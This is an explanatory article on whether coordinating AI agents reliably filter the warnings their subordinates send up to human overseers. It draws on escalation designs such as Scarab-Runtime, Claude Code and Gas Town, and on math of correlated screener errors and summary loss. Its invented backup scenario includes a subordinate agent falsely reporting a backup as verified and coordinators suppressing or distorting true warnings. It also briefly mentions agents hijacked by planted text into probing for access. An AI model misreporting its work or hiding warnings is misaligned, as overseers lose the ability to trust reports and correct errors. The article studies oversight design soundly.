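# Do coordinating AI agents reliably screen the messages they pass upward?

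## The claim that each level filters the one below

In a hierarchy of AI agents, some agents do delegated work and report to an agent above them, which decides what to pass further up. A person, or an agent that answers to a person, is at the top. Designers often count on the agents in the middle to filter what they receive by settling small problems, dropping mistaken reports and sending up only what deserves attention. People expect much the same of middle managers, and *What are hierarchical AI agents?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, makes that comparison explicitly. It describes a middle tier that turns broad goals from above into specific orders and consolidates the reports that come back.

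### Agents, coordinators and their contexts

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act. The model writes a request, such as to run a command or search the web, and the software carries it out and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, and this repeats until the model treats the task as finished. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop.

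An agent's context is the text available to it when it makes a decision: its instructions, earlier messages, and tool results. Saying that an agent "knows" something about its current task usually means that the fact is somewhere in this text. The model itself retains nothing from one step to the next. According to Slack's *Managing context in long run agentic applications*, the calling software has to send the complete message history with every request, up to a hard limit, and answers can get worse as the history approaches that limit. According to *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, adding material to a context also makes it harder for the model to pick out what matters now, even with plenty of room left.

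Delegation can avoid both problems. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts several other agents. It gives each one a written brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The brief matters because the new agent has little other information. Anthropic found that when the lead agent wrote only a short instruction, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

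A coordinator is the agent that hands out work and receives the reports. Some sources call it an orchestrator, manager, supervisor or parent. A subordinate is the agent that does the work. An agent in the middle of a hierarchy can be both. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a subordinate can start its own subordinates, by default up to three layers below the main conversation.

Each of these agents normally has a separate context. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a new subordinate does not see the conversation so far or the files the coordinator has already read. It receives a summary of the task, usually with the project's standing instructions, and returns only its final report. The exception is a "fork", a subordinate that inherits the whole conversation. The separation keeps search results and long logs out of the coordinator's context. It may also help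 with judgement. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, a reviewer with a fresh context did not choose the design under review, so it can criticise the design without contradicting its own work, but isolation is no "magic quality multiplier".

### The claim at its strongest

The case for filtering starts with the separate contexts of the coordinator and the subordinate, which mean that each has facts the other lacks. A subordinate sees one piece of work closely but little around it, while the coordinator has the reason for the task, the user's rules and the other subordinates' reports. Something that looks alarming to the subordinate can therefore have an ordinary explanation that the coordinator knows, and something that looks trivial can turn out to matter. The coordinator settles what it can and passes on the rest. The next level does the same with a wider view, so the final recipient,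 the person or top agent for whom a message is ultimately meant, sees only what no lower level could settle.

Claude Code applies this reasoning on a small scale. Its built-in code-search agent starts without the project's instruction files. Anthropic explains that the agent doesn't need most of the rules because Claude still has them in the main conversation when it reads the results.

Filtering at each level is supposed to save human attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that a single person cannot review every decision of a fleet of agents that run all day. Someone therefore has to ration scrutiny, and the proposed means is escalation, the passing of a problem or decision to a higher level because the lower one cannot or should not settle it. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, the cloud provider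 Amazon Web Services similarly advises its customers to put an automated first review in front of the human reviewers, so that people get only "the genuinely ambiguous cases". That first layer is a policy filter, not a coordinating agent, but it has the same purpose.

### The Scarab escalation tree

The claim appears unusually plainly in the design of Scarab-Runtime, a system for running agents on Linux. An agent that starts another becomes its parent, and the agents form a tree with one root. The last of the nine principles in the project's *Design Principles* is "Hierarchy Before Human", which means that escalations go to the parent first and only the root agent can turn to a person. The developers write that this keeps interruptions rare and "ensures escalations are resolved at the most appropriate level in the hierarchy".

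A watchdog program reads the log of everything the agents do and looks for the suspicious patterns listed in Scarab-Runtime's *Anomaly Detection*, such as a burst of refused requests (for example, five in thirty seconds). When it finds one, it records the anomaly and sends an alert to the agent's parent. The parent collects the alert from its mailbox and, according to Scarab-Runtime's *Hierarchy and Escalations*, can approve, deny or reroute it, or send it further up. If no agent handles the alert, it goes to the root agent and then to the human operator. Requests for extra permissions and reports of overspent budgets or departures from a declared plan travel the same way.

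A burst of refusals can mean that planted text has hijacked the agent and is making it probe for access, or that the brief named the wrong folder. The parent wrote the brief, so it has a fair chance of telling which.

But Scarab specifies only the route that escalations take. In the sample code for a parent agent, the loop that reads pending escalations ends with an instruction in a comment to decide between resolving and escalating. The quality of that decision depends entirely on the model and instructions the programmer supplies, and using the word "ensures" presumes that the decision will be good. The project's site, Scarab, also lists the software as "Pre-MVP", meaning it has not reached a first usable release, so its documents are evidence only of what designers expect.

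Claude Code similarly leaves the coordinator to do most of the judging of whether a subordinate's report is true and worth passing on. Software scans each report before the coordinator reads it, neutralises text that imitates the tool's own system messages, and flags certain suspicious phrases. Anthropic states that the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious. In one permission mode, a separate classifier also reviews the subordinate's work and report before delivery.

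Other systems share the general shape and differ in what the upper level may do:

- In Gas Town, an agent called the Deacon resolves a problem or forwards it to the Mayor, another agent, which resolves it or forwards it to a human Overseer. The default settings hedge, however: a message marked high or critical also goes to the person by email at once. Gas Town is a past design. Its author, Steve Yegge, wrote in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes that it "fell apart at the seams" with a later Claude model.
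- In the pattern that AG2's *Escalation* sets out for programmers, each tier either resolves a request or hands it to the next, and the most senior agent has no tool for handing anything on.
- *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a design for medical safety that borrows from the way clinics work, lets the upper tier refuse an escalated case and send it back.
- The manager in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) can reject a worker's output and oblige the worker to revise it.

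Together, these let a coordinator pass a message on, correct it, return it or stop it. Screening means choosing among these options based on the message's merits. A coordinator can relay a message, or restate it for the next level, without screening it.

### Four parts, and one message about a backup

The claim bundles four things that have to go right:

1. The subordinate raises the problem.
2. The coordinator recognises messages that are false or trivial.
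3. The coordinator lets the important ones through.
4. The coordinator restates them without distortion.

In an invented example, an administrator asks an agent to move a company's records to a new server overnight and then erase the old one. This top agent assigns the copying to a coordinator, which tells a subordinate to check the latest backup. The subordinate finds that the backup file is 212 gigabytes, while the previous one was 340. Without opening the file, it reports that the backup may be incomplete. That report has to pass through the coordinator and the top agent to reach the administrator.

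In the best case for the claim, the backup really is incomplete and both the coordinator and the top agent improve the message. The coordinator finds no reason for the smaller file and orders a trial restore, which breaks off partway through the invoices. It reports upwards that a trial restore failed and that recent invoices are missing. Only the top agent's context includes the fact that the erasure starts at six and can't be reversed, so it halts the erasure and asks the administrator what to do.

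The first part fails if the subordinate's brief asked only whether a backup exists. The subordinate sees the odd size but reports only that the backup exists, so the coordinator has no warning to screen. A very careful coordinator might ask about the size unprompted, but the design does not rely on that. Designers try to prevent such omissions with rules on what to escalate, though those rules can also fail.

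For the second part, the facts are different. The backup is complete, and the file is smaller because the coordinator moved 128 gigabytes of old scans to other storage on Thursday. A note about the move is in the coordinator's context. A good coordinator confirms that the numbers match, checks the list of files and closes the matter. A poor one forwards the warning to the top agent, which has no information about the scans, and the administrator gets a call at three in the morning. The warning is noise, meaning a message that is false, irrelevant or too minor to deserve the final recipient's attention. Letting it through counts as a miss because the coordinator failed to detect the fault in the message.

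A coordinator that misses a false message can do more harm than waking someone unnecessarily, because some false messages are reassuring. For example, a subordinate might report that it has verified the backup when it has only seen the file's name. If the coordinator accepts the report, the top agent erases the old server, relying on a backup that no one has checked.

The third part goes wrong when the backup is incomplete and the coordinator explains the warning away. Suppose Thursday's move involved only 20 gigabytes. The coordinator remembers the move, assumes it explains the warning without comparing the figures, and doesn't tell the administrator, so the erasure goes ahead at six. This is a wrongful stop, because the coordinator held back a true and important message.

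The subordinate's words were identical whether or not the backup was sound, so the coordinator had to check something beyond the report to tell the two situations apart. The pair also shows why misses should be measured alongside wrongful stops, since a coordinator can avoid every miss by closing everything, or every wrongful stop by forwarding everything. Scarab's stated aim of a low interrupt rate does not distinguish a good coordinator from one that closes every alert. An operator notices each needless interruption as it happens, but may not learn of a wrongful stop until the invoices are gone.

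In the fourth kind of failure, the message arrives but is distorted. The coordinator reports that the backup has finished, with a slight difference in size. The top agent sees no reason to act, because the report omits the doubt and the fact that no agent opened the file. The coordinator can also overstate the problem. If it writes that the backup has failed, it turns a suspicion into a fact, and the administrator may cancel a sound migration. Any summary has to leave something out, so the test is whether it would lead the reader to the same decision as the full message would.

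### Which evidence bears on which part

| Part of the claim | What an investigator has to observe | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The subordinate raises the problem | Whether an agent that meets a known problem reports it | Experiments on escalation; logs of failed runs |
| The coordinator recognises noise | How many false or trivial messages get past it | Experiments with planted errors |
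| The coordinator lets important messages through | How many true and important messages it holds back | Experiments that mix true warnings with false ones; complete logs |
| The coordinator restates without distortion | Whether facts, figures and doubts survive | Comparison of the text before and after relaying |

The controlled experiments mostly fix what the coordinator receives. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the subordinates' material in advance, change one property of it and observe how the senior agent's output changes. They say a senior agent's duties are to weigh what subordinates argue, verify what they assert, and relay their evidence along with its limits. Verifying belongs to the second part of the claim and relaying to the fourth. Weighing relates to the second and third, since an agent that merely counts opinions can accept a weak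 majority and ignore one well-founded warning. The design cannot test the first part, because no live subordinate decides whether to speak up.

Xie and colleagues chose this method because a final answer reveals little about how the senior agent reached it. An agent that weighs the reports and one that only tallies them can reach the same decision. Comparisons of whole teams, such as the hierarchical and flat teams in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, have the same limitation. They can show whether a manager improves the product, but not which of the four parts failed if it doesn't.

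In a related method, fault injection, the experimenter plants a known error or a faulty agent and measures how far the damage spreads. This is relevant to the second part, and is also the natural way to find out what happens when the coordinator is the faulty agent.

With several levels, one can calculate what reaches the top from the rates of misses and wrongful stops at each level, but the answer depends on whether the agents' errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur on the same cases. This may happen because the agents share a model. By default, a subordinate in Claude Code runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it. Agents may also share evidence. If the coordinator tells the top agent that Thursday's move explains the smaller file, and the top agent sees only that sentence, a second level of screening adds very little.

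Logs and operators' accounts come from real work, but they are weak evidence on the third part of the claim, because a message that a coordinator wrongly stopped never appears in what the final recipient saw. Finding one requires comparing the subordinate's own record with the coordinator's report. The records needed for this often exist. Claude Code stores each subordinate's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default, and Scarab's design has the watchdog log every anomaly before any parent agent can dismiss it.

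## Theory: how many errors and real alarms pass several screeners

Let d be the share of noise that one level of a hierarchy stops, and f the share of important messages that it wrongly stops. If a message must pass k levels with the same rates, and the levels err independently, the chances of passing each level multiply. Noise then reaches the final recipient with probability (1 − d)^k, and an important message with probability (1 − f)^k. Independence means that, among messages of the same kind, mistakes at earlier levels don't change the chance of a mistake at the next.

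Suppose subordinates send 1,000 messages, 20 of which are important, and each level stops 80% of the unimportant messages and 10% of the important ones. The table shows averages, so some counts are not whole numbers.

| Levels passed | Important messages left | Noise left | Share that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| 1 | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| 2 | 16.2 | 39.2 | 29% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 7.8 | 65% |
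| 4 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 89% |

With three levels, the final recipient reads about 22 messages instead of 1,000, and roughly two-thirds of them are real alarms. But more than a quarter of the real alarms are lost, even though each level stops only one in ten of those that reach it. Each added level also removes less noise for every alarm it loses. The first level removes 784 noise messages and loses two alarms, or 392 noise messages per lost alarm, while a fourth would remove about six and lose another 1.5 alarms, or roughly four per lost alarm. To keep 95% of the alarms through three levels, each level would have to hold f below about 1.7%.

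*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a rule for how checks raise precision, the share of accepted items that are good. Each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted item is good by the ratio of its acceptance rate for good items to its acceptance rate for bad ones. Here that ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so three levels raise the odds about 91-fold, from 20:980 to 1.86:1. A much harsher level, which stops 90% of the noise and 55% of the important messages, has the same ratio and so gives the same precision, but fewer than two of the 20 alarms would get through three such levels. An operator who looks only at the share of arriving messages that are useful cannot tell the two designs apart.

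### One approval or several

These losses come from requiring every level to approve. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1985 working paper published in 1986, the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared that rule with one that requires only a single approval, using investment projects as the example. In their hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards only the projects it accepts, and a higher bureau must accept them too. In what they call a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one firm rejects goes to the other.

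If the screeners are equally good in both systems, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. For messages, this means a hierarchy has fewer misses but more wrongful stops than a polyarchy. In a polyarchy of agents, several agents could each reach the final recipient. Gas Town's default of emailing the person at once about a critical message is a partial example, because it opens a second route that bypasses the Mayor.

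A committee, which requires a set number of approvals, falls between the two. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, added committees to the comparison, along with the cost of evaluating each project. With the rates from the worked example and three independent screeners, the rules give:

| Approvals needed | Important messages arriving | Noise arriving | Share that matters |
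|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.6 | 7.8 | 65% |
| Any two | 19.4 | 101.9 | 16% |
| Any one | 20.0 | 478.2 | 4% |

Sah and Stiglitz decide between the two pure forms by looking only at mixed reviews, where one screener accepts an item and the other rejects it. A polyarchy lets these items through and a hierarchy stops them, but the two systems do the same thing when the screeners agree. In the worked example, 3.6 important messages and about 314 noise messages get a mixed review. Letting them through is worthwhile only if losing an important message does more than 87 times as much harm as passing on a noise message. That is plausible when the message is about the only copy of a company's invoices, and much less plausible when it is about a formatting error.

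The answer also depends on how common real alarms are. If 200 of the 1,000 messages mattered, the threshold would fall from 87 to about seven. When good and bad items are equally common and both kinds of error are equally harmful, requiring only one approval is better if a screener is more likely to reject a good item than to accept a bad one.

The results so far assume that each screener's strictness is fixed. Sah and Stiglitz also let the screeners choose how strict to be, and those in a hierarchy can then be more lenient because someone else checks every project they accept. In one simplified case, with equal gains and losses, this partly reverses the earlier conclusion, and the polyarchy does better when fewer than half the projects are good. An AI coordinator can adjust its strictness in this way only if its context includes the fact that other levels screen before or after it. If a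 designer adds a level without changing the other agents' instructions, the outcome will probably be closer to the fixed-strictness result.

A chain can also give the same outcome as a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz show that this happens when the chain stops only what both levels veto. The lower coordinator then has to forward even the messages it would have stopped, marked as rejected. The higher coordinator reads everything, so much of the saving in attention is lost.

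### When screeners miss the same messages

Suppose that two screeners each miss a share q of the noise, and let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same messages. The probability that both miss is

q² + r × q(1 − q).

The term q² is the probability that both screeners miss if their errors are independent. The rest is the covariance of the two misses, which is how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. With q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the probability of a double miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times what it would be if the errors were independent. A second screener that copied the first one's verdict half the time and judged independently the other half would give the same probability.

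The second screener stops 80% of noise when tested alone, but only 40% of the noise that gets past the first screener, because it also mistakes many of those messages for real alarms. Testing a coordinator alone therefore overstates what it adds to a chain.

Correlation has a milder effect on important messages. If each of two levels wrongly stops 10% of them, and these errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 85.5% get through both levels, compared with 81% under independence. The mistakes more often fall on the same messages, so the two levels behave more like one and the second does less additional harm. Correlation hurts a polyarchy, however, because it relies on a second screener to rescue what the first rejected. The share of important messages that both screeners reject rises from 1% to 5.5%.

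For longer chains, a single correlation does not determine how many errors pass every check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) assumes that each wrong answer has its own probability of fooling a check. The wrong answers that survive several checks are disproportionately those most likely to fool a check, so each further check catches a smaller share of them. This decline occurs whenever the probabilities differ between wrong answers, and its size depends on how they are distributed.

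Correlated errors can have a large effect. If the correlation is 0.5 for both kinds of error, and the differences between cases follow the beta distribution that Han uses, Han's formulas predict that three levels will let through about 86 noise messages from the original 1,000, instead of eight, along with about 16.5 important ones. Precision is therefore 16%, compared with 65% if errors were independent.

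There may also be some noise that no level ever catches. If this is 5% of the noise, 49 of the 980 noise messages reach the top however many levels the designer adds. Extra checks can also lower precision. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers and 67% of right ones on average. Precision peaks at 79% with five checks and falls to 62% with 20, because repeated checks eventually reject most right answers, while some wrong ones almost always pass. Han validated the methods on simulated data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how real coordinators perform.

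### Why a shared model or shared evidence raises the correlation

Two screeners can make the same mistake without communicating. The classic evidence comes from an old method for making software reliable, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a vote among the outputs hides any one version's faults. The usual calculation of the benefit assumes that the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with students at two universities.

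The students wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an object on radar. After each had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but at least two failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 tests.

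The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision the program used. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, so that the faults left at the end are the shared ones. This second suggestion is directly relevant to chains of screeners.

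They warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and it concerned people rather than AI agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and found 429 coincident failures among 48 programs, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs of programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the reliability gain that independence would have allowed, and groups from mixed models achieved 44%. A second opinion can still be useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures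 per million tests from 387 to 131.

Models have a similar weakness when they judge work instead of writing programs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a model from the same family had written it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models also favoured their own errors on questions about medical images, even when the author's identity was hidden. A coordinator that runs on the same model as its subordinate therefore has to catch the mistakes that this model tends both to make and to accept.

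*SynthAVE* (2026) reports that errors among AI judges of product data had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Under the formula, two screeners that each miss 20% of noise messages would both miss 12.5% of them if they came from the same family and 9.4% if they came from different families, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Using different families would therefore remove only about a third of the excess over independence. This calculation is rough because the study measured both kinds of error together.

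The benefit of mixing models also varies between tasks:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but so did models that were simply more accurate.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, errors correlated strongly across all models and not detectably more within a family.
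- *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less in common among three leading models that checked agents' work against a list of requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%.

A designer would therefore have to measure r for the particular agents and messages. Han shows that two verdicts on each of a set of known errors are enough to estimate r, provided the errors come from the agent whose work the screener will check.

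Using different models can provide no benefit if they rely on the same evidence. In the backup example, running the top agent on another company's model doesn't help if the agent reads only the coordinator's conclusion about Thursday's move. If it also receives the two file sizes and the size of the move, it can do the subtraction itself. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, recommends checks like this, which use a tool or a formal rule, because they don't necessarily fail in the same places as a language model.

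### A hub that catches a fixed share of errors

Banu also has a theorem about wide hierarchies, where many subordinates report to one coordinator, or hub. Suppose n workers each do a separate part of a job, and each part is wrong with probability p. The job fails if any wrong part gets into the result. Banu divides the job's probability of failure by p to get an amplification factor, which is how many times more likely the job is to fail than one part is to be wrong.

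Without a check, the factor is at most n. If the hub detects a share d of the errors, the factor is at most n(1 − d). This is because a part does damage only if it is wrong and the hub overlooks it, which has probability p(1 − d), and the chance that at least one of n such events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. In Banu's example, three agents each write one part of a software change, and each part has a 10% chance of error. The change fails 27.1% of the time without a reviewer and 14.3% of the time with one that catches half the errors.

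Banu states three assumptions: the workers err independently, any surviving error spoils the result, and the hub's detection rate is about the same for every part. The first probably fails for real coordinators, because their subordinates often share a model and a brief. The upper limit of n(1 − d) still holds, since adding up the chances does not require independence. But shared errors can lower d, because Banu's hub finds errors partly by comparing the workers' outputs, and workers who have all misread the brief in the same way will agree with one another.

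The assumption of a fixed detection rate is the most doubtful. An average over easy and hard errors is good enough for a single hub, but not for a second hub above it, which receives only the errors that the first one missed. The detection rate d may also change as the team grows. With five workers and d = 0.8, the limit on amplification is 1. Doubling the team raises the limit to 2 if d stays at 0.8, but to 5 if the extra reports crowd the hub's context and d falls to 0.5. Banu notes that published measurements rank unchecked and hub-led teams as the theorem predicts, but they do not estimate d.

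The assumption that any surviving error spoils the result is too pessimistic for some jobs, since a result can often tolerate a small mistake. The theorem is also too optimistic, because its hub never damages correct work. Suppose the reviewer in Banu's example also rejects 10% of the correct parts. It then has about a 25% chance of blocking at least one correct part, while lowering the risk of failure by only 13 percentage points. If the reviewer sends the part back to its author, this creates some extra work. If the part is a true warning and the hub drops it, higher levels never receive the warning and can't correct the mistake.

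## Theory: what a layer loses and what attention it saves

A coordinator usually restates the messages it passes on, so a report can lose content even when the coordinator lets it through. Information theory limits what restating can achieve and shows what a coordinator needs in order to do more good than harm.

### A report made only from another report

Let X be the fact that matters, such as whether the backup is complete. Let Y be the subordinate's report and Z the coordinator's version of it. If the coordinator makes Z from Y alone, Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality then holds:

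I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the average amount by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality means that Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. The two sides are equal when Z keeps all of Y's information about X, so a summary can be much shorter than the original without losing any of that information.

Suppose the backup has a 50% chance of being complete, and the subordinate's report is right 90% of the time. The report then contains 0.53 bits of information about the backup, out of the one bit needed to be certain. If the coordinator reverses the report's meaning 10% of the time, its version is right 82% of the time and contains 0.32 bits.

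The statistician David Blackwell proved a version about decisions in 1951. Z is a "garbling" of Y if someone could produce it from Y by a fixed rule, perhaps with some randomness, without looking at X. A reader with unlimited attention and perfect reasoning never does better with the garbled report than with the original, whatever the decision and however serious each possible error. This is because such a reader could apply the coordinator's rule to Y and make the same decision they would have made from Z.

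Conversely, if one report is not a garbling of another, it is the more useful of the two for some decision. Many pairs of summaries therefore have no ranking that holds for every decision. A note giving the two file sizes and a note reporting that no agent has opened the file are each better for some purpose, and a coordinator that doesn't know about the erasure at six has little basis for choosing between them.

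Stopping a message is also a garbling, since silence is one of the values Z can take. So for Blackwell's ideal reader, a coordinator that works only from its subordinates' reports is at best harmless. There are two ways to avoid this conclusion.

One way out is for the coordinator to have its own evidence, W. The limit then becomes I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, W), which can be well above what the subordinate's report contains. Examples of such evidence are the coordinator's note about the scans it moved on Thursday and the result of a trial restore. The other way out applies when the final recipient has limited attention and would leave the full report unread or half understood.

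### Teams that share the same evidence

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends this argument to whole systems of agents. In its model, agents pass messages along a network without loops, and the last agent makes a decision or refers the case to a person. All the agents draw on a common signal, such as the user's request and the retrieved documents. An agent may also receive its own signal from outside, such as a tool's output or a database record. Reliability means a low expected loss, which measures how bad the system's decisions are on average.

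Under their theorem, if no agent receives a new signal from outside, no arrangement of agents can beat a single ideal decision maker who sees the common signal. Every message in such a network comes from that signal and from random choices unrelated to the right answer. The network can therefore only choose an action based on the common signal, which the ideal decision maker already does as well as possible. Adding a planner, a critic and a reviewer that all read the same documents doesn't change this.

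The theorem depends heavily on comparing the team with an ideal decision maker, who knows the right probabilities, reads everything and reasons without mistakes. No language model does that, so the theorem doesn't imply that one real agent will beat a real team. A coordinator may well notice an implication of a report that a weaker or busier reader would overlook. And if agents gather their own evidence, the team can beat any single agent that lacks it. In that case, the theorem shows only that an ideal reader with all of the evidence would do at least as well as the team.

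Ao and colleagues also measure the loss from compression by how far the final message shifts an ideal reader's beliefs from those the full evidence would support. Suppose that in half of cases the evidence implies a 70% chance that the backup is incomplete, and in the other half a 10% chance, but the coordinator always writes "slight difference in size". The reader's best estimate is then 40%, which is off by 30 percentage points in every case. If the penalty is the squared error in the probability, the loss is 0.3², or 0.09, per case.

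A related result is that an agent should refer a case to a person whenever the expected loss from its own best decision exceeds the loss from having the person review it. If the agent sees a 2% risk of losing the invoices, and losing them would be 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, the expected loss equals 20 interruptions, so it should interrupt. This rule is optimal only for the information the agent has, so a top agent that receives the bland sentence about file size can follow the rule perfectly and still let the erasure go ahead.

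In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Ao and colleagues tested language models on a controlled set of problems. One agent working alone answered 90.7% correctly. They then passed the problems through relays of agents:

| Agents in the relay | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

The later agents never saw the original question, so they could not recover anything the first agent left out. This makes the experiment a harsher test than a hierarchy whose upper levels know the task. The loss also doesn't seem to be a fixed percentage per level, since it was almost 50 percentage points at the first handoff and adding a third agent caused no further loss. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, attributes the collapse to stages that transform the content, and found that a strong model told to copy faithfully kept at least 97% of the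 facts over six handoffs.

A later version of the work by Ao and colleagues isolates the value of new evidence more cleanly. A planner assigned service tasks to providers using only short reports from other agents, and got five of eight assignments right. A fresh reviewer with the same reports also ended with five right. A reviewer that could open the complete source records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight cases are few, but the result is supported by a calculation showing that every decision by the planner and the first reviewer was already the best that the reports allowed, so more thought could not have helped.

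The later version also gives a reason not to judge a summary by how often the reader can act on it at once. Suppose a report has room for only ten yes-or-no answers. It can state which of ten dedicated machines are free, or it can give the location of one spare machine among 1,024 possible places. If each dedicated machine is in demand more often than the spare, the list of free machines gives the most correct immediate answers. But when a request for the spare arrives, finding it can take up to 1,023 checks. Reporting the spare's location instead leaves at most one check for any request. A coordinator that has to cut something should therefore prefer to cut what the next level can easily look up, rather than what the next level is least likely to need.

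### Why a lossy report can still help

Limited attention easily reverses Blackwell's conclusion. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 messages are important. If the person at the top has time to read only 240 and there is no coordinator, they read 240 at random and find 4.8 important ones on average. One level of screening leaves 214 messages, so the person can read them all and finds 18 important ones.

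A second level would cut the pile to about 55 messages, but it would also lose almost two alarms. That is worse for this reader, who already had time for all 214 messages, although the time saved would be valuable to someone who could read only 60. The comparison also assumes that the reader can't tell from subject lines which messages to read, and a reader who can would need the coordinator less.

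A language model's work gets worse as its context fills, not at a fixed number of messages. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, and describe a capacity limit as their only addition to Ao and colleagues' model. They treat a task as a chain of steps, where the chance of failing at a step rises with the amount of text in the agent's context. Handing the work to a fresh agent with a short summary removes most of that text, but every handoff risks leaving out something needed. Handing over is worthwhile once the failures avoided outweigh that risk.

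Their illustrative case is an agent reconciling a ledger. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text, and a handoff summary takes 300. Every extra 1,000 tokens raise the chance of failure at a step by about half a percentage point, and a handoff adds a one-time risk of about two points. If the agent hands over after ten transactions, its successor starts with 3,700 fewer tokens, which lowers the risk at each step by roughly 1.8 points and offsets the risk of the handoff by the second step. If the agent hands over after only two transactions, its successor starts with 500 fewer tokens, which lowers the risk by a quarter of a point per step, so offsetting the handoff takes eight steps.

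Anchan and Sen then measured both quantities for one model on a real version of the task and predicted that splitting the work among agents would start to work better at a length of ten transactions. Splitting did work better at 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They ran nothing shorter than 20, so the crossing point is untested. Their agents also pass work along a line rather than up a hierarchy. The same trade-off should apply to a coordinator that chooses between reading ten full logs and ten summaries, but the figures won't carry over.

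The two effects may also interact in a way the simple model leaves out. An agent writes its summary at the end of a stretch of work, when its context is fullest. If a fuller context makes summaries worse, waiting longer to hand over increases the loss from the handoff as well as its benefit.

### Loss across levels in human organisations

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms and government offices. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) assumes that each subordinate fulfils only a fraction α of a superior's intentions, and that no later level makes up for the loss. With n levels there are n − 1 links between them, so α^(n − 1) of the original intention survives. The same arithmetic applies to reports passed upward. If each of six levels passes on half of what it receives, 1/64 arrives, a loss of 98.4%.

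If the rate of loss is constant, the part of a message that survives shrinks exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Gordon Tullock, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, described the error as growing exponentially instead. That is not quite right, because each further link does a little less damage than the one before.

The 98.4% loss is also easy to misread, because Williamson's formula doesn't separate information the top needs from information it can do without. The hierarchy has still worked if the 1.6% that reaches the top is the warning about the invoices.

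The formula does help in choosing between wide and tall hierarchies. A hundred workers need three levels (two links) if each manager has ten subordinates, but four levels (three links) if each can handle only five. With a loss of 10% per link, 81% of the information reaches the top of the wide hierarchy and 73% reaches the top of the tall one. But managers with fewer subordinates can give each more attention, so they should lose less per link. If they bring the loss below about 6.8%, the tall hierarchy does better. A designer who adds a layer of coordinators to relieve an overloaded one is assuming that the loss per link will fall enough to make up for the extra link, usually without having measured the loss before or after.

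People tend to favour good news when they pass information upwards. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumes that officials act at least partly in their own interest, and concludes that their distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. The people at the top then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions. Downs expanded the theory into a book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). *Information Filtration in Organizations* (O'Reilly and Roberts, 1974) reports three role-playing experiments in which people passed favourable information upwards more readily than unfavourable information, and held back more when they distrusted the recipient.

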